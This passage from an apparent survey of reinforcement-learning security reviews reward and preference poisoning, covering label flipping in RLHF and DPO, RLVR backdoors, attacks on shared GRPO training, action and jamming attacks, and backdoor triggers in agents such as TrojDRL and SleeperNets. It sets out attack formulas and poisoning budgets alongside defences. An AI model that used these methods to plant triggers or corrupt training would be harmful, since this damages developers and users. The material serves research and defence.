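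A one-step choice shows how this can happen. Suppose an action's reward is 0.6 times a single feature. The target action has a feature value of 0.5 and earns 0.3, while its rival has a feature value of 1 and earns 0.6. The attacker must keep the target's reward at 0.3, so the weight has to stay at 0.6. The rival therefore still earns 0.6, and the attack fails. Now suppose the rival's first feature is 0.8, and there is a second feature that is 0 for the target and 0.6 for the rival. The attacker can set the second weight to −0.5. The target still earns 0.3, but the rival appears to earn only 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18, so the attack succeeds.

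The test assumes an attacker who knows the features, rewards and transitions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed a black-box attack, and proved under further conditions that its total cost grows roughly as the three-quarters power of the number of episodes. Another attack might still work even if the black-box method fails.

They tried the test on three simulated control tasks. Because the tasks are not linear, they first trained a neural network to produce an approximately linear version of each. They collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, then attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

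| Task | Attacker's aim | Attack succeeded on "vulnerable" versions | Attack failed on "robust" versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Make a two-legged robot run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | Make a car climb the wrong hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold a pendulum sideways instead of upright | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but by this measure up to 12% of the versions predicted to be robust did not resist the attack. The same task could also receive either label, because the network learned a different linear version each time. The test therefore classifies a particular representation of a task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that its guarantee may not hold for the original task. A robust result also applies only to the chosen target policy, so an attacker might still be able to install a slightly different policy that does as much harm.

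### Defences against false rewards and transitions

No learning algorithm can detect every reward attack from the data alone. An agent that always sees a cost of 2.3 in a state receives the same information whether the true cost is 2.3 or an attacker has raised it from 1. A defence therefore needs an assumption about the attack, such as a limit on how much the attacker can change or a guess about what the attacker wants.

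Even a rough guess about the attacker's aim can help the agent. Suppose the agent suspects that the attacker wants it to stop in A and may have raised the cost in B by up to 1.3. If the suspicion is right, stopping because the reported costs favour it loses up to 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. If the suspicion is wrong, going on loses only 2.07 − 2 = 0.07. An agent that wants to limit its worst loss should therefore go on. The same reasoning would mislead the agent if the attacker wanted it to go on and had lowered the cost in B.

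Several papers propose defences. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues place *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Banihashem and co-authors, among robust training and detection schemes. They also cite methods that tolerate a limited amount of reward manipulation. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work on tolerating corrupted data, including COPA, which certifies policies learned from stored data against poisoning, and a policy-gradient method designed to withstand strong corruption.

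Engineers can also make the task itself harder to poison. Zhang and colleagues suggested designing rewards so that the best action beats the others by a wide margin, which keeps the agent safe under larger changes to the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would not help against an attacker who can scale up the false rewards too. For attacks on transitions, Rakhsha and colleagues' lower bound on how much the attacker must change them implies that engineers should keep states close in value. The bound rises when states are closer in value because sending the agent to a different state then does less to change its preferences.

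### Why there are more proofs here than in sensing

The theorems on reward attacks cover large classes of problems, but most of the experiments in those papers are tiny. Huang and Zhu's reservoir has three states, and Rakhsha and colleagues' 2020 simulations have four and nine states. Research on sensing attacks offers fewer guarantees but has larger experiments, on Atari games, simulated humanoids and superhuman Go programs.

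The mathematics probably explains much of the difference. In the Q-learning update, the reward is just an added term, and for a fixed policy the values are linear in the rewards. An altered observation usually passes through a neural network, whose response is much harder to describe with an equation. Reward attacks also become harder to analyse when a neural network estimates the values, as in the deep RL agents that Xu and colleagues attacked.

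The authorship is also concentrated. Xuezhou Zhang is an author of the 2019 paper on stored data, the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks, the 2021 paper on unknown learners and the 2026 paper on linear problems. All four treat the reward as a number that the attacker overwrites directly, so they don't cover attacks that poison the human preferences from which a language model's reward may be learned.

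## How did work on reward attacks change with language models?

In RLHF, developers infer the reward from people's choices between answers rather than writing it down as a number, so an attacker falsifies those choices instead of overwriting the reward.

### From comparisons to rewards

Annotators see a prompt x and two answers, A and B, and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to give each answer a score R that predicts these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

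P(A preferred to B) = exp R(x, A) / [exp R(x, A) + exp R(x, B)] = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the chance that people prefer A is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. RL then tunes the language model to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the original model, because without one it tends to end up producing nonsense.

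Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 prefer A. The reward model that best fits these votes scores A higher than B by ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If an attacker reverses 24 of A's votes, the difference becomes ln(49/51), or about −0.04, and RL now pushes the language model towards B. This new form of reward attack gives the attacker less control than overwriting the reward values directly, because a label can only favour one answer or the other. But the reward model generalises, so false labels also change the scores of answers that no annotator has seen.

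Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It treats the logarithm of how much more likely the tuned model π is than the original model π₀ to give an answer, multiplied by a constant β, as that answer's reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)])

Training adjusts the policy π directly to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, so a flipped label affects the policy without first changing a separate reward.

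### The first experiments

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an annotator who can only flip preference labels and wants the model to give longer answers. Longer answers cost more because providers often charge by length. The researchers flipped labels in comparisons where the shorter answer had been preferred, but avoided the comparisons that mattered most for safety.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a secret word to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one, so that the trained model will give harmful answers to any request containing the word. In the dataset they used, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked its two answers, so other annotators could not outvote a dishonest one.

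In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new preference comparisons without changing the existing ones. They wanted the model to praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, without any trigger.

| Paper | Model (billions of parameters) | Data altered | Effect | Normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA (7) | 5% of labels flipped | Answers 36% longer on average | Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% |
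| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 (7 and 13) | About 5% of comparisons | Secret word unlocks harmful answers | Reward model still accurate without the word |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 (11) | 1% or 4.6% more comparisons | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded | Reward model still about 72% accurate |

The effect depended on which labels Wang and colleagues flipped. When they chose at random from the comparisons in which the shorter answer had been preferred, answers became only 16% longer, and the share of harmful answers rose to 13.7%.

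Rando and Tramèr found the reward model much easier to corrupt than the language model. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present, but the backdoor needed about ten times as much poisoned data to survive the RL stage. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, by contrast, each round of RL usually made the planted opinion more common. RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, which may explain part of the difference. A model gives a favourable mention of Coca-Cola more readily than a harmful answer, and Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put the wanted answers into the examples that the model imitated before RL. Their attack succeeded whenever the model gave the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers when RL began.

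They also found a partial defence. A reward model trained on clean data rarely chose the planted answers until those answers made up most of the candidates, so developers can limit the damage by getting the two models' training data from different sources.

Later papers studied other targets and attackers. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) applied label flipping to DPO. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker was the platform that ran the training. It reversed comparisons on a chosen topic, so the data could be corrupted even if every annotator was honest.

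### How many labels must an attacker flip?

Theorists then asked how much data an attacker must change, as Huang and Zhu had done for numerical costs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analysed attackers who add comparisons, and found that the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This is only mildly reassuring, because the proportion can still be small. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) showed how to modify a poisoned dataset so that it teaches the same rewards with fewer flipped labels.

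Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out exactly what one flip does to DPO. They assumed a log-linear policy, in which each answer has fixed features and its probability depends on a weighted sum of them. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula. The comparison contributes β(σ(z) − 1)v to the gradient that steers training. After a flip it contributes βσ(z)v, so the flip adds

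βσ(z)v − β(σ(z) − 1)v = βv

This shift does not depend on the model's current weights, so an attacker who knows the features can compute the effect of every flip before training starts. The attacker then looks for the smallest set of flips whose shifts cancel g, the gradient that clean data would produce at the attacker's target policy, so that training settles at that policy.

Finding such a set is computationally hard in general, but the minimum size has a simple lower limit. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that v has a length of at most 2, which means that one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β:

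number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

If β is 0.1 and g has a length of 4, the attacker needs at least 20 flips. Some targets are impossible to reach with any number of flips, because the attacker can use only the comparisons already in the dataset. Yang and colleagues also proved conditions under which no set of K flips can succeed, for example when the individual shifts are short and point in very different directions.

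They tested two search methods on comparisons derived from Reddit votes. Each test started from a planted set of flips known to work. With 50 comparisons and seven planted flips, both methods found all seven. An attacker can therefore find an efficient attack in a small dataset where one exists, but the tests did not measure how often one exists or use a full language model.

### A defence against flipped labels

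*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), by the same authors, uses the constant shift for defence. Flipping a label doesn't change the length of βv, so a defender can rank comparisons by their potential influence without knowing which labels are false. The Trim-K method deletes the K most influential comparisons, while a softer version gives them less weight.

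If an attacker flips at most K of N labels, the gradient under Trim-K differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(error from deleting clean data) + K × s / (N − K)

where s is the influence of the most influential comparison left. Yang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far the trained policy can move. The guarantee assumes a log-linear policy, training that stays within a bounded region, and a defender whose K is at least the true number of flips.

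The guarantee limits the damage but does not prove that trimming helps. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest influences divided by N. The fully explicit bound for Trim-K adds two terms to this one, so it is never lower. A sharper bound can be lower, but it depends on the clean labels, which the defender does not have.

The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 labels and measured the distance between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. When they flipped the most influential comparisons, Trim-K cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, but this attack suits the defence because Trim-K deletes those same comparisons. Trimming helped much less against their own targeted attack. A penalty for moving away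 from the starting policy gave a distance of 0.130 by itself, and adding Trim-K lowered it only to 0.118. Against smaller attacks, the harm from losing clean data could outweigh the benefit of trimming.

### When a program checks the answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or tests the code. Attackers then have no preferences to falsify. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concludes that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, is essentially robust to preference poisoning by design, provided that a trusted party runs it.

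That is correct for preferences, but an attacker can also use the prompts. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) described such an attack in *Backdoors in RLVR*, published two months earlier, in April. They tied checkable questions to harmful requests so that a model that refused the request received no reward for the question. The program checked only the answer to the question, so it rewarded compliance.

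About 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training data, were enough to plant a backdoor in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the models gave harmful answers in 60% to 76% of tests, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Their accuracy at mathematics, science and programming hardly changed. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned prompts as the training set grew. Existing defences reduced its success by only about 10% on average. Its main weakness is the trigger, a long set of instructions that is easier to spot than a single word.

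Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attacked training that several parties share. Each participant writes answers to the training questions and sends them to the others, and everyone learns from the whole collection. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four participants, one of them an attacker, each write three answers to a question. All three of the attacker's answers are correct, as are three of the other nine. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every correct answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. GRPO gives every word in an answer that answer's advantage. If the attacker has added an irrelevant phrase to a correct solution, the honest participants' models learn the phrase along with the mathematics.

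When one in four participants was dishonest and the models had 1.5 billion parameters, the planted phrase appeared in almost all of the answers from honest participants' models within 40 rounds of training. Teaching these models that 2 + 2 = 5 worked about 90% of the time, and making their programs load a library the attacker chose worked just over half the time. Another attack more than doubled the length of their answers.

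Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first requires all participants to run the same model, so that each can check whether that model could plausibly have written every word it receives. This check stopped the planted phrase and the library, but not the false sum. The second used a separate language model as a judge. It stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but the judge also rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. Neither defence stopped the needlessly long answers, which were correct and came from the model itself.

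*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews related research on error-prone checking programs. That research treats the errors as noise, so it belongs with work on robustness.

### One literature or two?

The theorists come largely from classical RL security. Yang and colleagues review attacks on ordinary RL in both of their papers, citing Huang and Zhu, Zhang and co-authors, and Rakhsha and co-authors. Lai had earlier helped design attacks on agents' actions. Singla and Radanovic, who co-wrote *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning*, also worked on Rakhsha's 2020 paper about poisoning the environment.

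Most of the experimenters (Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Blagoev and colleagues) place their work among attacks on classifiers, language models or distributed training, and their reviews of related work do not discuss the classical reward attacks. Wang and colleagues mention those attacks in one sentence.

Researchers who study preference poisoning can also miss each other's work. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack* and Yang and colleagues' attack paper each claim to give the first theoretical analysis of their version of the problem, and the later paper does not cite the earlier one.

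General surveys of RL security have been slow to connect the two groups. Demontis and colleagues omit RLHF, while Wu and colleagues have a category for rewards that could include poisoned preferences, but no category specific to human feedback.

Shared citations are a poor test of whether two papers study the same problem. Preference poisoning is a reward attack whichever earlier work the papers on it cite, so it belongs in a count of RL security research. Poisoning DPO is a borderline case because DPO has no trial-and-error stage, but the attacker, the data and the aim are the same as in other preference poisoning.

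### What happens to the counts

Including this work changes the trend after 2021. The papers discussed above and others cited by Guo and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues include at least 13 from 2023 to 2025 on attacking language models through human feedback or RLVR. The table adds these to the attack papers in the survey by Demontis and colleagues, counting each in the year it first appeared.

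| Year | Attack papers in the survey | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 12 |
| 2022 | 4 | 4 |
| 2023 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 2 | 6 |
| 2025 | 6 | 12 |

The number of attack papers still dips after 2021, as in the survey, but is back at its 2021 level by 2025. The figures added to the survey's are minimums because they come from a few bibliographies rather than a systematic search. At least three more attack papers appeared in 2026.

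The 13 added papers also change the ranking of attack types. Twelve of them corrupt human feedback and would raise reward attacks from 10 entries in the survey's table to about 22, almost level with the roughly 23 for test-time attacks on observations. The thirteenth, by Blagoev and colleagues, corrupts the answers from which the models learn, not the reward. Guo and colleagues' attack does not alter the reward program either. Both attacks corrupt what the reward is applied to, which attackers can do even when they cannot reach the reward itself.

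More than half of the 22 attack papers from 2023 to 2025 concern rewards, so Huang and colleagues' statement that most of the research dealt with rewards fits those years better than the period they were describing. This count excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a finished model ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks change what the model observes at test time, so including them would probably put observations far ahead of rewards. Excluding them makes sense because they target language models however their developers trained them, whereas preference poisoning targets the training itself.

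## Why did attacks on actuation and on signal timing stay rare?

Surveys of RL security agree that few papers cover attacks on an agent's actions. Attacks that block or delay signals have received even less attention.

### Learning from an action that never happened

An attacker who alters an observation makes the agent wrong about the world but right about what it did, and altering an action has the opposite effect.

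Suppose an agent driving a car nears a junction and can brake, coast or accelerate, for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The task then ends, so each action's value equals its reward, and the agent has already learned all three values. An attacker wants the agent to coast, so whenever the agent chooses to brake, the attacker makes the car accelerate instead. The agent receives 0 and updates its estimate for braking. With a learning rate of 0.5, that estimate falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Coasting, at 0.5, now has the highest estimate, so the attacker rarely has to intervene again.

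The action attacker can only substitute actions the car can take. If the attacker wants the agent to accelerate, no substitute for braking or coasting earns less than 0, so the attacker can't make either look worse than accelerating. A reward attacker would report a reward of −1 instead. The action attacker could swap braking and accelerating, and the agent would learn to choose "accelerate". But the car would then brake every time, so the attacker would have to intervene at every step and would do no harm.

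*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) shows that changing an action in the agent's stored record has the same effect on learning as changing the executed action. The paper describes the change to the record as trivial to defend against, presumably because the agent knows which action it chose. Detecting a change to the executed action would require a separate measurement of the action carried out.

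### Attacks with a limited budget

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed two attacks on trained agents. The simpler one treats each step separately. When the agent chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, the attacker looks for the change δₜ that does the most damage within a budget b:

minimise over δₜ: R(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ) + later rewards, subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ b

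The attacker does not know the true reward function, so it uses the agent's own action values or probabilities as a guide.

The second attack has one budget, B, for a window of H steps. The attacker simulates the window in a copy of the environment, works out a change for each step and divides the budget among the steps. It applies the first change, then plans again with the remaining budget. This lets it use more of the budget on the steps where a change matters most.

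Lee and colleagues reported their main results on Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent fires a spacecraft's main and side engines to land it. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack reduced the agent's reward. Raising the budget to 5 gave the simpler attack a visible effect, and the look-ahead attack then cut the reward severely. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened the attacks.

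In one episode the craft landed, then took off again and hovered until time ran out, wasting fuel. The attacker had mostly altered the main engine, because pushing a landed craft sideways would not have reduced its reward any further. Lee and colleagues suggested that engineers could use such attacks to find the actuators that most need protection.

These attackers are otherwise powerful, since they can read the agent's network, run its training environment and change its commands directly. The experiments also did not test whether a monitoring system would notice the changes.

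### Poisoning through actions

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to teach an agent a chosen policy by changing its actions during training. Their white-box attacker leaves the agent alone when it follows the target policy. Whenever the agent does anything else, the attacker substitutes the worst available action, as in the example of the car that learned to coast. They proved that

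expected number of changed actions ≤ R(T) / Δ

R(T) is a limit on the agent's regret, the total reward it loses over T steps compared with the best policy. Δ is the smallest gap, in any state, between the value of following the target policy and the value of the worst action. If the regret is at most 1,000 over a million steps and Δ is 0.2, the attacker changes at most 5,000 actions on average, or 0.5% of them. As with reward attacks, the attacker needs fewer changes when the agent learns well.

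A black-box attacker must learn which action is worst. When the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker usually substitutes the target action, which helps it estimate how good the target policy is. With probability 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, it instead tries the action that could be worst given the evidence so far. Against one form of Q-learning, the number of changed actions grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

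Liu and Lai tested the white-box and black-box versions of the attack against three learning algorithms, in a ring of ten positions with five possible moves. Over a billion episodes, the black-box attack performed almost as well as the white-box one. The proofs cover only problems that fit in a table. They also require the target policy to be better than at least one alternative in every state, which excludes the attacker who wants the car to accelerate.

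The restriction is more serious when several agents learn together. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in some games no attack on actions alone can succeed while changing few actions, even if the attacker knows the whole game. The target policy may already give one agent the worst possible result, so the attacker cannot make that agent's alternatives look worse. Attacks on rewards alone can also fail if the false rewards must stay within the normal range.

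Combining the two solves the problem for the attacker. When an agent disobeys, the attacker executes the target action anyway and reports a reward of 0. Disobedience then has no effect on the world and earns nothing. For m agents, the expected total of changed actions and changes to rewards is at most

2m × R(T) / (smallest reward under the target policy)

This attack needs no prior knowledge of the game, but the attacker must control both signals, and the target policy must always give every agent some reward.

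### Training against altered actions

The main defence is to train the agent while an adversary interferes with its actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two forms of interference. In one, the adversary takes over completely with probability α. In the other, it always has partial control:

executed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action

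If α is 0.1 and the agent steers fully right (+1) while the adversary steers fully left (−1), the resulting steering is 0.8. The first form resembles a sudden push, and the second a constant force, such as extra weight on a robot.

Tessler and colleagues trained the agent and the adversary together on simulated robots. In most tasks, both methods outperformed ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot. But in a pole-balancing task, agents trained against sudden takeovers did worse than those trained ordinarily. Tessler and colleagues suggested that the adversary was too strong, or that settings chosen for a hopping robot did not suit the pole.

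Their tests used random actions and altered body weights, so they measured robustness rather than security. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) developed the theory of the takeover version, in which the agent seeks the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, did test against deliberate attacks. Several of them had worked on Lee's paper, and they used its simpler attack at every training step on Lunar Lander. An average reward below 1 roughly means that the craft crashes or flies out of the frame, while 2.5 or more means that it lands and switches off its engines.

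| Attack | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Trained agent, no attack | Trained agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on one engine control | 2.21 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Spread over both | 2.21 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The trained agents scored higher under attack than without it, probably because they had never trained without an attacker. Training against the spread-out attack also lowered their performance in normal conditions. Tan and colleagues used the same kind of attack for training and testing, so the results don't show how the agents would cope with the look-ahead attack or with an attacker trained against them. Retrained Go programs were defeated by new attackers trained against them.

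### Work from 2024 to 2026

Researchers have continued to study altered actions, though often as part of another problem. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) compares random and hostile changes to the actions of robots that learned from stored data. It finds the hostile changes with an evolutionary search, which tries many changes and looks for those that lower the robot's average reward most.

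*TooBadRL* (2025) alters actions to help plant a backdoor. When the trigger is present during training, the attacker replaces some of the agent's chosen actions with the one it wants the agent to learn. Unlike Liu and Lai's attack, *TooBadRL* records the substituted action, so the agent learns from the action that was actually carried out.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes another method of training against altered actions and describes this kind of robustness as less explored than others. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) still uses Lee's 2019 paper as its example of an attack on actions.

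A search for recent action attacks can also return papers on sensing attacks. In *BadWAM* (2026), the attacker alters the camera image sent to a robot controller that predicts the future as well as choosing actions. The paper calls the attack "action-only" because the attacker tries to change the robot's actions without regard to those predictions. The attack cut one controller's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%.

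### Blocked and late signals

In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Huang and Zhu separated attacks that block state signals (denial of service) from those that falsify them (integrity attacks).

The effect depends on which signal the attacker blocks. Without observations, an agent has to act without seeing its current situation, and without rewards it has nothing to learn from. If a command does not arrive, the result depends on the actuator. For example, a car whose steering keeps its last angle will drive straight on at a bend. The attacker has in effect changed the action, but could not choose the new one.

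Huang and colleagues argued in 2021 that such attacks deserved more research because they are considered the most common attacks on networked systems but very few papers had studied them for RL. They asked when jamming would do the most damage, and whether an attacker could teach an agent a chosen policy by jamming alone. They gave no figures for how common the attacks are, and attacks can be common on networks in general without being common on RL agents. Their argument is stronger for agents that depend on remote sensors or controllers.

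Delay had already received some attention. Huang and colleagues cited a 2003 paper that handles a fixed delay of d steps by converting the task into a larger one without delay. The agent must remember its last d actions as well as the last state it observed, so the number of situations it must distinguish is multiplied by

(number of available actions)ᵈ

The Tartu car has thirteen steering settings, so a delay of three steps (0.3 seconds) would multiply the number of situations by 13³ = 2,197, even without counting its acceleration settings.

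Lancewicki and co-authors, whom Huang and colleagues also cited, studied an attacker who chooses how many episodes late each batch of feedback arrives. The agent's regret, its total loss compared with the best policy, grows roughly as √T + √D, where T is the number of episodes and D is the total delay. If each of 10,000 episodes has a delay of 100, these terms are 100 and 1,000, so the delay accounts for most of the regret. The average regret per episode still shrinks as training continues, so this attacker slows learning without stopping it. The result covers late feedback but not late observations, which could make a car crash long before the average improves.

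Research on jamming also predates the 2021 review. *Adversarial jamming attacks and defense strategies via adaptive deep reinforcement learning* (2020) cites two other papers from that year on jamming and RL agents that choose wireless channels. These attacks could also count as environment attacks, because jamming changes which channels work and doesn't necessarily cut the agent off from its observations or rewards.

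One later example is *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis on agents that track their progress through a task with a simple set of rules called a reward machine. Its "blinding" attacks hide events that the rules depend on. These attacks can make an agent fail, but making failure likely takes so much tampering that they may be easy to detect.

The surveys are a poor guide to how much other work exists on these attacks. Wu and colleagues list five targets, but none covers blocked or late signals. Demontis and colleagues mention the links between a car's sensors, controller and actuators, but refer readers elsewhere for the security of control components. Papers on jamming may also appear in communications journals that surveys of RL security rarely cover.

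### Possible reasons for the shortage

The best-supported explanation is that control engineers already study these attacks. Lee and colleagues cited earlier work on actuator attacks that escape detection and on controllers that recover from attacks, and wrote that deep RL research had relatively ignored the issue. Tan and colleagues described an attack that changes commands faster than the sensors take readings, along with controllers designed to counter it. These citations show that another field had already studied much of the problem, but not that RL researchers neglected it for that reason. Work on controllers that don't learn also leaves out the poisoning attacks Liu and Lai describe, which only affect controllers that do.

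The design of test environments may explain why there is little work on jamming, although this is conjecture. In a typical simulator, the agent submits an action and immediately gets back an observation and a reward. There is no communication channel to jam, so the researcher has to add one and decide what happens when a message is lost. But this does not explain why attacks that alter actions are also rare, since adding a number to an action is at least as easy as altering an image.

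Attacks on actuation may also have stayed rare because an attacker who controls the actuators doesn't need a clever method. Someone who can turn a car's wheels at will can crash it without studying its policy. The experiments by Lee and colleagues offer some support, because the advantage of planning ahead shrank as the attacker's budget grew. Planning ahead matters most to an attacker who can make only small changes or must avoid detection. The argument is weaker for poisoning, because a poisoned agent continues to misbehave after the attacker has lost access.

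The shortage also depends partly on what is labelled an attack. Lee and colleagues listed eight attack methods, five that altered the agent's state and three that altered its actions. Two of those three were their own, and the third was the adversary that Tessler and colleagues had built to train more robust robots. A count that includes such training methods will find more work on altered actions than a count of attacks alone.

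## How are hidden triggers planted in a trained agent, and can they be found?

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes a small part of an agent's training so that the agent learns to respond to a trigger, such as a mark on a screen. The attack can combine altered observations, rewards and actions.

### How an agent learns a trigger

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in agents learning to play six Atari games. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch and sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the attacker's target action, or −1 if it takes any other action. The agent learns that the target action is best whenever the patch is present. The attacker leaves the other training steps unchanged, so the agent also learns to play the game properly.

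Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. A weak attacker tampers only with the training environment and must wait for the agent to try the target action. A strong attacker, such as a company that trains the agent for a client, also replaces the agent's action on the poisoned steps, using the target action half the time.

Altering 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%, was enough to plant the backdoor. The poisoned agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger patch was present. In Breakout, the strong attacker's agent lost a life after an average of 24 steps with the patch on screen, while a clean agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the poisoned agent lasted an average of 660 steps and the clean agent 613, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

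Many later papers report two measures, one for the agent's behaviour with the trigger and one for its behaviour without it:

attack success rate = average probability of the target action when the trigger is present

benign return ratio = poisoned agent's return without the trigger / clean agent's return

An ideal attack scores 100% on both. The success rate does not measure harm, because the target action may be harmless in some states. Other papers count games won or robot trials, so success rates may not be comparable across papers.

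### Making the false rewards work

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that fixed rewards such as +1 and −1 can fail to plant a trigger. Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which brings a reward of 1 on every later step, or the attacker's target action, which ends the game with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe action is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. If the attacker sets the immediate reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for the safe one, the safe action is still worth −1 + 9 = 8, compared with 1 for the target action, so the agent ignores the trigger. The attacker would need rewards beyond ±4.5, or ±49.5 with a discount factor of 0.99.

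SleeperNets solves this by subtracting the value of whatever comes next:

false reward = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × V(next state)

V is the return the agent can expect from the next state onwards. When the agent adds this future return to the reward, it cancels the V term in the reward, so the target action is always worth 1 and every other action 0. In the example, the safe action gets a false reward of −9. The attacker also adjusts the reward for the preceding step so the trigger does not distort what the agent learns about ordinary states.

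This attacker has broken into the computer that runs the training. After the agent finishes an episode, the attacker estimates V from what happened, then edits the stored observations and rewards before the agent learns from them.

In six simulated tasks, including driving and trading, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time, with a benign return ratio of at least 96.5%. Rathbun and colleagues compared it with a weakened version of TrojDRL, which they had prevented from changing actions so that both attacks had the same access. That version succeeded between 57.2% and 99.8% of the time. In a motorway merging task, SleeperNets needed to alter only 0.25% of observations to succeed more than 95% of the time. In Breakout, where the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100%, the share of altered observations fell to 0.001%.

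However, the false rewards can be easy to spot. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacks produced rewards from −5 to +6. A one-line check would catch these values, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range, which defeats the attack.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) therefore keeps every false reward within the normal range. The attacker finds a step where the agent's action led to a high return, adds the trigger to the stored observation, and replaces the stored action with the target action. In the example, the record would show the target action leading to the safe action's return of 9. The agent learns to expect a high return from the target action whenever it sees the trigger. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in several environments, although it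 was limited to altering a set share of training steps. A separate log of the agent's choices would expose the rewritten actions, unless the attacker could edit that log too.

Other work has widened the range of behaviour an attacker can plant. *UNIDOOR* (2025) gives each of several triggers its own target action. It also covers continuous actions, such as a steering angle, which Kiourti and colleagues left for future work.

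### Triggers that an opponent performs

All these attackers must add a mark to what the agent observes. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) instead used an opponent's movements as the trigger, in simulated two-player games like those Gleave and colleagues used.

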